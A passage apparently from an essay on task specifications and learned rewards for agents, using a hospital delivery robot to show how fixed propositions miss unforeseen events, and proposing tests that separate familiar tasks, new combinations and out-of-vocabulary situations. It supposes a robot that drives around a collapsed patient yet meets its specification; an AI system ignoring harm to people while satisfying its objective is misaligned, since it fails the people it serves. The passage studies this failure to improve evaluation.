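None of these systems had to handle a condition outside its vocabulary, because the researchers fixed the propositions before training. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent with sensors only for blue regions can't learn to reach a green one if the regions are placed randomly.

The formula must give the same result for any two deliveries that produce the same sequence of labels, whatever else happened. Suppose the hospital robot drives around a patient who has collapsed in the corridor and delivers the medicine on time. Its labels are *medicine* and then *ward*, as in a good delivery, so the robot satisfies its specification.

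A learned reward can respond to more than those three propositions. It might score the delivery lower if the training clips included robots stopping for people in trouble. If they didn't, its score is an extrapolation, and a preference for quick deliveries would probably make it wrong.

A test should report performance separately on new examples of familiar tasks, new combinations of known steps, and situations that the propositions can't describe. A single average would let good results on the first two hide failures on the third. The third group should come from people who neither wrote the rules nor chose the training comparisons, because they are less likely to share the designers' blind spots. Nurses and porters could describe unusual events from their shifts, and engineers could stage them in a simulator.

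The robot can't be expected to handle all of these cases well. A more useful measure is how often it stops and calls for help when it should, and how often it does so needlessly on ordinary trips. Once the team adds a proposition for collapsed patients, that case no longer tests how the robot handles the unforeseen, so each round of testing needs new cases.
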